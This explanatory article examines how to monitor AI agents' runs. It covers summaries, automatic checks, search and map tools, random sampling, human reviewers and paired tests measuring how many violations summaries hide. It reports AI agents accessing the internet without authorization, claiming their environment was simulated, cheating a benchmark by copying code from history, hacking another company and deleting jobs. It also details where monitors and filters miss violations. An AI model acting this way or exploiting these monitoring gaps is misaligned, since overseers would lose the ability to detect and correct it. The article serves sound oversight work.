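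Another way to give a monitor less to read is to show it only recent steps. In *StepShield* (2026), a model that judged each step caught 58% of violations when it saw only the current step, 62% when it also saw the previous five, and 60% when it saw all earlier steps. The differences are small, and the runs had at most 20 steps. Five steps would be too few for the approval rule, because the payment in run A came 12 events after the change and 24 after the approval. The monitor would also need the carried state, in this case "no valid approval for $5,300".

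### Ways to divide the work

The table compares six methods of review by what they could find in the invoice runs.

| Method | What it could find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Summary first, with links to the record | Run A, if the summary includes the approved amount | The links lead only to what the summarizer noticed |
| Program that checks every event | Run A, and any other payment without a matching approval | Rules that depend on meaning, and rules nobody wrote |
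| Step-by-step review by a model or person | Run C, as the agent sends the false message | False alarms from models, lapses of attention in people |
| Search by question | Run D, if someone asks about promises | Someone has to think of the question |
| Map of many runs | A new habit, such as emailing suppliers far more often | A violation that happens once |
| Full reading of random runs | Any of them, if the run is in the sample | Reviewers can read only a small share |

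**Links to the record** are useful even to a monitor. Sun and colleagues built a tool that groups the original text of a record by what the user asked for, what the agent did and what it replied. The tool uses no language model, rewrites nothing, and keeps the location of every piece. All eight models they tested cited correct evidence more often with it. For the three models in the length comparison, the gain was about 11 percentage points on the longest third of sessions. But the best score across all sessions was only 61%. Finding the right passage also doesn't guarantee understanding it, since one model cited correct evidence more often with the tool but described the decisions slightly less accurately.

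**Automatic checks** are the natural choice for any rule that a program can test. Comparing the approved and paid amounts takes no judgment, and a program does it as reliably on the last event as on the first. If a model checks each event instead, its false alarms accumulate. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) gives the probability of at least one false alarm in a compliant run as

$$1-(1-p)^n,$$

where $p$ is the probability of a false alarm on one call, $n$ is the number of calls, and the errors are independent. With $p$ at 1%, a compliant run of 20 calls has an 18% chance of being flagged. For a company with 1,000 such runs a day, this means about 180 false alarms. A run with 554 calls, like the one Pilditch and colleagues examined, would almost certainly be flagged. Real errors tend to cluster, which lowers these figures, but a second check is still necessary. The guard in *AgentPolicyForge* rejects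 an alarm if, for example, it rests on an optional instruction or on a rule that doesn't apply to that agent.

Programs and models can also share the work. *ScopeBench* (2026) combines their verdicts as

$$\hat{Y} = M + (1 - M)J,$$

where $M$ is 1 if a program has verified a violation and $J$ is 1 if a model judge finds one. The judge can search the full run and open any step with its context, and it must cite the tool call and the clause it breaches. It can add violations but can't remove one that the program has verified. In the invoice runs, the program would handle payments and the judge would look for false statements and broken promises.

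Step-by-step review lets someone stop a payment before it goes out, but people find it hard to keep up. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight participants described switching between an agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missing actions because the screen changed so fast. It makes sense to save live human review for the few steps that nobody can undo.

**Search tools** let a reviewer search thousands of runs at once. Transluce's Docent turns a question in ordinary language into precise criteria, then finds and counts matching passages. In one demonstration, it revealed that an agent's test environment lacked software packages the agent was trying to use. Adding them raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%. Asking "In which runs did the agent promise to ask first?" would probably bring up run D, but a reviewer would ask that only if they already had promises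 in mind.

**Maps** are for reviewers who don't yet know what to ask. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) uses a model to summarize each action in about ten words, plus about ten more on its apparent purpose. It then places similar actions close together on a map and highlights areas where one group of runs, such as one model's runs, has far more actions than the others. A reviewer can click on a point to read the original action.

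On a benchmark where agents had to rewrite deleted code, the map showed that one model was often browsing the project's history, from which it copied the original code. After the maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50% to 18.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 described a similar action from another benchmark as routine until Zhong and colleagues told it about the exploit. In three tests, a reviewer following Hodoscope's suggested order would reach the first confirmed case of cheating after 1, 4 and 3 actions on average, compared with 6, 91 and 29 when choosing at random.

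The summaries work well here because they drop details. Without summaries, actions cluster by project instead of by purpose, and in one test the first case came after 31 actions instead of 3. But dropping details is a drawback for the approval rule, because the payments in runs A and B would both be summarized as something like "paid an invoice" and placed at the same point. Zhong and colleagues also warn that a misbehavior found in very few runs may not form a visible cluster, and that one equally common in every group won't stand out.

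A reviewer can pass on what they learn from the map to an ordinary monitor, but should test whether it helps. Adding six examples of cheating to GPT-4.1's instructions raised its detection rate from 36% to 44% at a false alarm rate of 5%. GPT-5.4-mini's detection rate fell from 86% to 58%, perhaps because the examples narrowed what it looked for.

### How well people review agents' work

All these methods eventually send some runs to a person, who may also miss the violation. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents. Some of this oversight happened before the agent acted, such as setting limits and planning together. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe the developers' checking as spot checks and rules of thumb more than full review.

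*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 12 people in each, of a web-browsing agent that shows its steps and short summaries of them. In the first, participants used the agent to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Another participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained two.

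The second study compared three ways of condensing a finished run. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants correctly rejected it 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, so the ranking is tentative. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the one-sentence summary that fits both run A and run B also describes a process that looks reasonable.

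In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the detailed record. Participants who found an error took 230 seconds on average instead of 271, but overall accuracy hardly changed (77% against 73%). Those who missed an error were more confident than with the ordinary display (4.8 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale). The check marks may have contributed, because they followed the agent's own account, and a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green check. For the approval rule, it would be safer to show reviewers the two amounts, $4,800 and $5,300, than a check mark next to "approved".

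Reviewers also miss errors when they can see the full work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent that sometimes made errors the automatic tests didn't catch. The participants could read and run all the code, but fixed only 28 of 71 such errors (39%). For 34 of the 43 errors they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 on the others, so review time was a better sign of a good review than confidence.

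A visible failure may keep people alert only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden errors when the task just before had failed visibly, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the hidden error. These samples are small. None of the studies asked people to check whether an agent had permission or kept its promises, so detection rates for violations of process rules could be higher or lower.

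### Anthropic's search through 481 million records

The incidents in which Claude models gained access to real systems led Anthropic to search its records, first quickly and then far more broadly. In July 2026, it scanned about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. To disclose any incidents soon, it used an agentic search, in which a model decides what to look for and which records to open. The scan found three incidents. It missed a set of records from other tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR.

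In an agentic search, a model can follow up a surprising clue and interpret what it finds. But it can't find a violation in records that nobody thought to include, and reviewers have no assurance that it has covered everything. A list of all test runs, with the check's result next to each, might have exposed the gap before Anthropic came across it during other work.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, including training environments, sub-agents' logs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, flagged 9.2 million records, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

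The search is good evidence about unauthorized internet access but almost none about missing approvals. Its first scan could catch internet access even when the agent mistakenly believed that the site was simulated, because the web address would still appear in the record. But the scan would miss any violation that left no such sign. If the invoice agent paid through an internal tool and wrote to its colleague in a chat window, runs A and C could both be among the 472 million records that Claude never reviewed.

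At the second stage, Claude could judge whether an agent had done something harmful with its access, but it was subject to the same weaknesses as any model that reads long records. The runs in the four incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of work each, and one of Anthropic's other monitors had accepted Mythos 5's claim that its environment was simulated. The search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but four is a small number. A reviewer that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, and Anthropic already knew of these four when it designed the search.

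Reading records at random would have been a poor substitute. The first three incidents comprised six runs, and a reviewer who read 3,000 of the 141,000 records this way would have had about a 12% chance of opening at least one of those six runs.

### Reading runs at random

Random reading works better for violations that are more common, and it doesn't depend on anyone guessing what to look for. If a share $p$ of runs contains a violation and a reader always spots it, reading $n$ runs at random finds at least one with probability

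$$P = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

Suppose one run in 1,000 contains a violation. A reviewer who reads 300 runs has a 26% chance of finding at least one violation, and a reviewer who reads 3,000 has a 95% chance. The tool-call log of an invoice run is about 1,900 words long and takes seven to eight minutes to read, so one person would need about a week to read 300 runs and more than nine weeks to read 3,000.

Readers miss some violations. If a reader spots a violation with probability $d$, then $p$ in the formula becomes $pd$. Dissanayake and colleagues measured a detection rate of 39% for hidden coding errors. At that rate, 3,000 runs would give a 69% chance of finding a violation, and a 95% chance would take about 7,600 runs. If a program checks the amounts first, the reader can concentrate on messages and promises.

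A sample of full records can show how far to trust the summaries, even if it is too small to find rare violations. The overseer draws the sample from runs whose summaries look clean. Suppose a company has 30,000 runs in a month. The summaries flag 600, and reviewers confirm violations in 200 of those. The overseer then reads 300 of the other 29,400 runs in full and finds three violations, or 1%, which suggests about 294 among all the unflagged runs. By that estimate, the summaries caught about 200 of 494 violations, or 40%.

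The estimate is rough. With three violations in 300 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 0.2% to 2.9%, so the summaries may have caught as few as 19% of violations or as many as 77%. Finding no violations wouldn't prove that the summaries work, either. When $n$ runs contain none, the upper 95% limit on the rate is about $3/n$. For 300 runs that limit is 1%, so nearly 300 violations could still be among the runs that passed.

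Once the runs have ended, a program should choose which ones are read in full, so that neither the agent nor the reviewer can influence the choice. The company can read a larger share of the runs with large payments, provided it samples at random within each group and weights the results to correct for the different sampling rates. Whoever reads a full record should form a view of it before seeing the summary, since a plausible summary can make an error harder to notice.

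If the sample reveals a violation that the summary didn't show, the overseer can identify the missing detail and search earlier records for the same pattern. For run A, a program could search the whole year's log in minutes and list every payment that differs from the approved amount.

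## Testing how many violations a summary hides

Reading a random sample of full records can show that summaries hide violations, but it usually turns up too few violations to show which kinds are hidden most often. A company can find this out faster by deliberately creating violations and counting how many of each kind its reviewers detect from the summaries. A summary can get a high rating while hiding every violation, so asking people to rate summaries would be easier but wouldn't show what they hide.

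### What quality ratings measure

For the monitoring system that Sumers and colleagues described in 2025, members of Anthropic's Safeguards team compared summaries of single interactions with the original text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the summaries, which covered both real use and deliberate tests by staff. The team rated whether each summary was accurate (free of invented content) and complete (capturing everything important), answering "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No". If "Mostly", which allowed minor deficiencies, counts as a pass along with "Yes", 96% of the summaries were accurate enough for judging harm and 98% were complete enough.

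The sentence "Approval was obtained, the amount was corrected and the invoice was paid" would probably pass as well. It contains nothing invented, and a rater who wanted to know what the user was trying to do would find little missing. It leaves out the approved amount, which is a minor detail for that purpose, but an overseer can't check the approval rule without it.

When violations are rare, summaries can omit all of them and still score high on completeness, even with strict raters. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs contain a violation, and the summaries omit every violation but are otherwise perfect. Raters who noticed every omission would still rate 98% of the summaries complete.

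Agreement rates have the same weakness. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) tested a detector of whether agents had actually verified their work. A human reviewer found no verification in 75 of 81 runs, so a detector that always returned "no" would have agreed with the reviewer 93% of the time. The real detector's kappa was only 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

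For reports that combined many summaries, Anthropic measured how often the harm ratings matched reviewers' judgments. But reviewers opened the interactions only when a report looked suspicious, so a violation that the report left out could easily have gone uncounted.

In October 2026, Nagarajan and colleagues came closer to measuring the loss. On 100 runs and eight rules about single actions, their small model ranked a violating run above a compliant one 88% of the time when given either the full run or a prose ledger, but only 74% when given a concise summary. Length may explain part of the difference, because the summaries stopped at about 1,200 tokens, and a prose ledger limited to 1,600 tokens reached only 82%.

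### Setting up a paired test

Nagarajan and colleagues could measure detection because a script had computed the right answer for each run and rule. A tester who creates the violations also knows the right answers. In a paired test, the two runs in each pair have the same task and result, but only one contains a violation. Runs A and B are such a pair. In the clean partner of run C, the agent would read the manager's approval of $5,300 before telling the colleague about it, and in that of run D, the manager would agree to the email before the agent sent it.

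The tester can produce these runs by running the agent in a simulated company and changing when it learns of the missing delivery charge. Editing the record of a finished run takes less work, but every later event has to fit the change. If the approval's timestamp is now later than that of the next event, a reader may notice the edit instead of the violation.

The company's usual summarizer then summarizes every run with its usual instructions. One group of overseers reads the full records and another reads the summaries. Both groups get the same list of rules. No overseer should see both runs of a pair, because comparing them would reveal the violation. It also helps if the groups swap formats halfway through and read new runs, so that a difference in skill between the groups doesn't distort the result.

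For each run, the overseer answers "violation", "no violation" or "cannot tell", and identifies the step that broke the rule. If the overseer didn't have to identify the step, one who flags run A because of a typing error in the supplier's name would get credit for finding the missing approval. "Cannot tell" needs its own column in the results, since those runs should go to someone who reads the full record. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues offered participants a similar answer and decided which tasks it was correct for before the analysis.

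The test should also include ordinary clean runs that aren't part of a pair. If half of all runs contain a violation, the overseers will soon expect violations and read more carefully than they do at work. For invoice runs, 400 full records take about 50 hours to read.

### Calculating the loss

Suppose a company tests 200 runs with violations and 200 clean ones. All the numbers in this example are invented.

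| Kind of violation | Violating runs | Detected from full records | Detected from summaries | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized step | 80 | 72 | 48 | 33% |
| Deception midway | 60 | 48 | 15 | 69% |
| Broken commitment | 60 | 50 | 27 | 46% |
| All | 200 | 170 | 90 | 47% |

The loss rate $L$ compares the number of detections from summaries, $D_S$, with the number from full records, $D_F$:

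$$L = 1 - \frac{D_S}{D_F} = 1 - \frac{90}{170} \approx 0.47$$

When this company's overseers review summaries instead of the full records, they therefore miss 47% of the violations they could have detected. This percentage excludes the 30 violations that they missed in the full records.

To find the uncertainty, one can use the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio, treating the two groups' results as independent:

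$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{90} - \frac{1}{200} + \frac{1}{170} - \frac{1}{200}} \approx 0.084$$

This gives a 95% confidence interval for the loss of about 38% to 55%. The intervals for each kind of violation are wider: 19% to 45% for unauthorized steps, 27% to 60% for broken commitments and 51% to 80% for deception. The company can be fairly confident that its summaries hide deception more often than unauthorized steps, but it can't yet say how broken commitments compare with either.

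The true uncertainty is probably larger, because runs of the same task tend to resemble each other. Two hundred runs of 20 tasks contain less information than 200 unrelated runs. Nagarajan and colleagues allowed for this by recalculating their main results on random samples of whole tasks as well as random samples of runs.

The 90 violations detected from summaries may not all be among the 170 detected from full records. Perhaps 82 were detected both ways and 8 only from the summary, because the shorter text made them easier to notice. In that case, summarizing hid 88 violations and revealed 8, for a net loss of 80. Examining the 88 hidden violations is the best way to find improvements.

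**False alarms** on the clean runs matter just as much, because an overseer who flagged everything would detect every violation. Say the overseers wrongly flag 10 of the 200 clean runs from full records (5%) and 16 from summaries (8%). In a month with 10,000 runs, of which 100 contain a violation, the two kinds of review would produce these results:

| Review based on | Violations detected | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
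|---|---|---|---|
| Full records | 85 | 495 | 15% |
| Summaries | 45 | 792 | 5% |

Overseers who read the summaries detect fewer violations and create more work. If they had raised fewer false alarms than overseers who read the full records, the comparison would be harder to interpret, because they might just have been less suspicious. When the overseers are models that give scores, the tester can set both groups to the same false alarm rate before comparing detections.

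The study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues shows why both figures are useful. With the checklist format, participants caught wrong answers at the highest rate and also accepted every correct answer. With the flowchart they accepted 92% of correct answers, and with linked text 83%. So the checklist's advantage doesn't seem to come from making people more suspicious in general, although each format had only one task with a correct answer.

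### Testing the whole chain

The paired test assumes that someone reads the summary, but in a large company a run first has to pass through several automatic stages. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examined how developers review their own agents' actions after the fact. Anthropic and OpenAI test their monitors with synthetic attacks, transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions a misaligned agent might take. Anthropic reports how often its monitor flags these transcripts. But later filters can discard a flagged transcript before a person sees it, and the published figures don't show how many reach a person.

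OpenAI's monitor caught everything employees reported, but GovAI points out that this is weak evidence of the monitor's reliability if employees notice only the obvious cases.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes a process in which a monitor flagged about 10,000 cases a week, a second model filtered out common kinds of false alarm, and a summarization tool condensed the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 transcripts a week. In a pilot evaluation, the monitor detected 91% of 187 synthetic runs with subtle attacks, but Anthropic had not evaluated the second model's filtering.

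The volume has since grown to roughly 100,000 flagged transcripts a week, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). People review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Most of the unreviewed flags are presumably false alarms, and a good filter would discard few real problems, but outsiders can't tell how well the actual filter works.

Some violations never reach the monitor. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's monitors checked 25% of consequential tool calls by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models used tools. These rates may be out of date, because Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, also from August, reports that the company had extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

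High coverage can also mislead. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites an OpenAI figure that less than 0.1% of traffic is unmonitored. But OpenAI's monitors missed the Hugging Face incident, in which the company's internal models hacked another AI company, because the monitors didn't run on the cybersecurity tests involved. The paper also mentions a METR assessment that found Anthropic's monitoring entirely missed calls by sub-agents. In a run done mostly by sub-agents, like the one Pilditch and colleagues examined, such a gap would leave most of the work unmonitored.

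A company can estimate the whole chain's detection rate by multiplying the rates of its stages. In the example below, the monitor's 91% comes from Anthropic and the reader's 45% comes from the invented paired test. The other two rates are also invented.

| Stage | Share that gets through | Violations left out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor reads the run | 80% | 160 |
| The monitor flags it | 91% | 146 |
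| The flag survives the filter and reaches a person | 60% | 87 |
| The person detects the violation from the summary | 45% | 39 |

$$0.80 \times 0.91 \times 0.60 \times 0.45 \approx 0.20$$

A person learns of only about 20% of violations, although the best rate for a single stage in the chain, the kind of figure that gets published, is 91%. If that person reviewed the full record instead of a summary and detected 85% of the violations in it, the total would rise to 37%. No improvement at the last stage could raise the total above 44%, because the other violations never reach that stage.

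The multiplication is exact only if each rate is measured on the violations that got through the earlier stages. A subtle violation may be hard for the monitor, the filter and the person to catch, while those that reach the person may be easier to catch than average. Also, Anthropic measured its 91% on attacks, and a monitor that looks for sabotage might well not flag an honest mistake like the one in run A. It is safer to insert test violations at the start and count how many someone reports at the end.

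GovAI recommends that companies publish the results of such tests. They would report the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection. The delay can matter as much as the detection rate. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic did not find a January incident until August. After seven months, a supplier's bank would be unlikely to return a mistaken payment.

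### Planted violations and imperfect judges

Finally, GovAI recommends that synthetic attacks resemble real ones, since the other figures mean little if they don't. Test violations may be too easy to detect. A tester who plants an unapproved payment tends to make the lack of approval obvious, while a real agent might treat a message that says "Fine, go ahead with the usual supplier" as approval to pay $5,300. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) examines how much a monitor's measured miss rate varies with how the test violations are produced.

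Planted violations can also leave signs of editing. To check for this, the tester can give some readers the runs but not the rules and ask which runs look artificial. If they pick out the violating runs more often than chance, the test partly measures how well people spot edits.

Nagarajan and colleagues changed the rule instead of editing the records. In one kind of pair, they checked the same run against two spending limits, one a cent above its largest purchase and the other a cent below. A reader that judges only whether a run seems suspicious can't get both right. On 50 pairs with opposite correct answers, the small model got both versions right 88% of the time with the prose ledger and 60% with the full run. A larger model got both right 92% of the time with the full run. On 50 pairs where the rule change should not have affected the answer, the prose ledger did worse than the full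 run, at 74% against 86%. This method suits rules about amounts and recipients, but an overseer still needs altered runs to test whether a summary preserves the order of events.

The best supplement is a collection of natural violations found in earlier incidents and random readings. The total number of these violations is unknown, but two reviewers can estimate it roughly by reading the same full records separately and comparing what they find. Suppose the first finds 50 violations and the second finds 60, with 40 found by both. The second reviewer caught 40 of the first's 50, a detection rate of about 80%. If the 60 violations are 80% of the total, this suggests there are 75. The true number is probably higher, because violations that are hard for one reviewer to see are usually hard for the other.

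Readers who miss violations in the full records also distort the loss rate, making summaries look better than they are. If better readers of the full records detected 190 of the 200 planted violations instead of 170, the loss would rise from 47% to 53% with no change in the summaries. In the ledger experiments described earlier, a small model caught 60% of certain violations from a ledger and 6% from the full run, which gives a loss of minus 900% and reflects the model's trouble with long records. The full-record group should therefore include the strongest readers available, and the company should report, alongside the loss, the share of all planted violations that each group detected.

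Whoever grades the answers can also make mistakes. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, one author reviewed 90 runs with the automatic labels in view and, for 67, confirmed all the labels in one step. The paper acknowledges that this favors agreement with the labels. In a paired test, the grader shouldn't know whether an answer was based on a full record or a summary.

### Finding the cause of each miss

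In the invented example, readers of summaries missed 110 of the 200 violations. The tester knows which events reveal each violation, so they can trace that evidence from the log to the summary to the reader's answer. The counts below continue the example.

| Where the evidence stopped | How to recognize it | Misses | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | The full record lacks an event or field that the rule needs | 12 | Log the missing field |
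| Summary | The full record has the evidence, but the summary doesn't | 70 | Add a field or carried state for the rule |
| Reader | The summary has the evidence, but the reader didn't act on it | 28 | Put the two facts side by side, or have a program compare them |

A better summarizer can't reveal violations that were never logged. ai.rud.is describes such a case from Anthropic's August report. An employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and one of its sub-agents deleted a large number of jobs. People found out only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

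When the summary is at fault and a model has condensed the run at several levels, the tester should check the lowest level first. If the approved amount is already missing there, changing the instructions for the higher levels won't help.

The reader of run A's summary may have missed the violation because the summary omits the approved amount, or might have missed it even with the amount included. The tester can find out by adding "The manager approved $4,800" to the summary and giving it to new readers. If most of them detect the violation, the omission caused the miss. If most don't, the summary needs more than the missing fact.

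Recording only that "the reader missed it" is also too vague to act on. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced failures in runs where one agent was supposed to check another's work. The standard label "incorrect verification" fitted 44 runs, but the errors in them had five origins, including 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications and 6 corrupted handoffs. The checking agent would have needed to look at something different for each origin. When a reader misses a violation, the tester should therefore write down the comparison the reader failed to make, such as the approved amount against the amount paid.

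Readers may be a larger problem than the invented counts suggest. In 72% of the failed runs in that study, the record contained information that contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These agents were in the middle of a task, so overseers with a list of rules may do better.

After changing the log, the summarizer or the display, the company should repeat the test with pairs it did not use to design the changes. A summarizer that has learned to report invoice approvals may still leave out a manager's approval of a refund.
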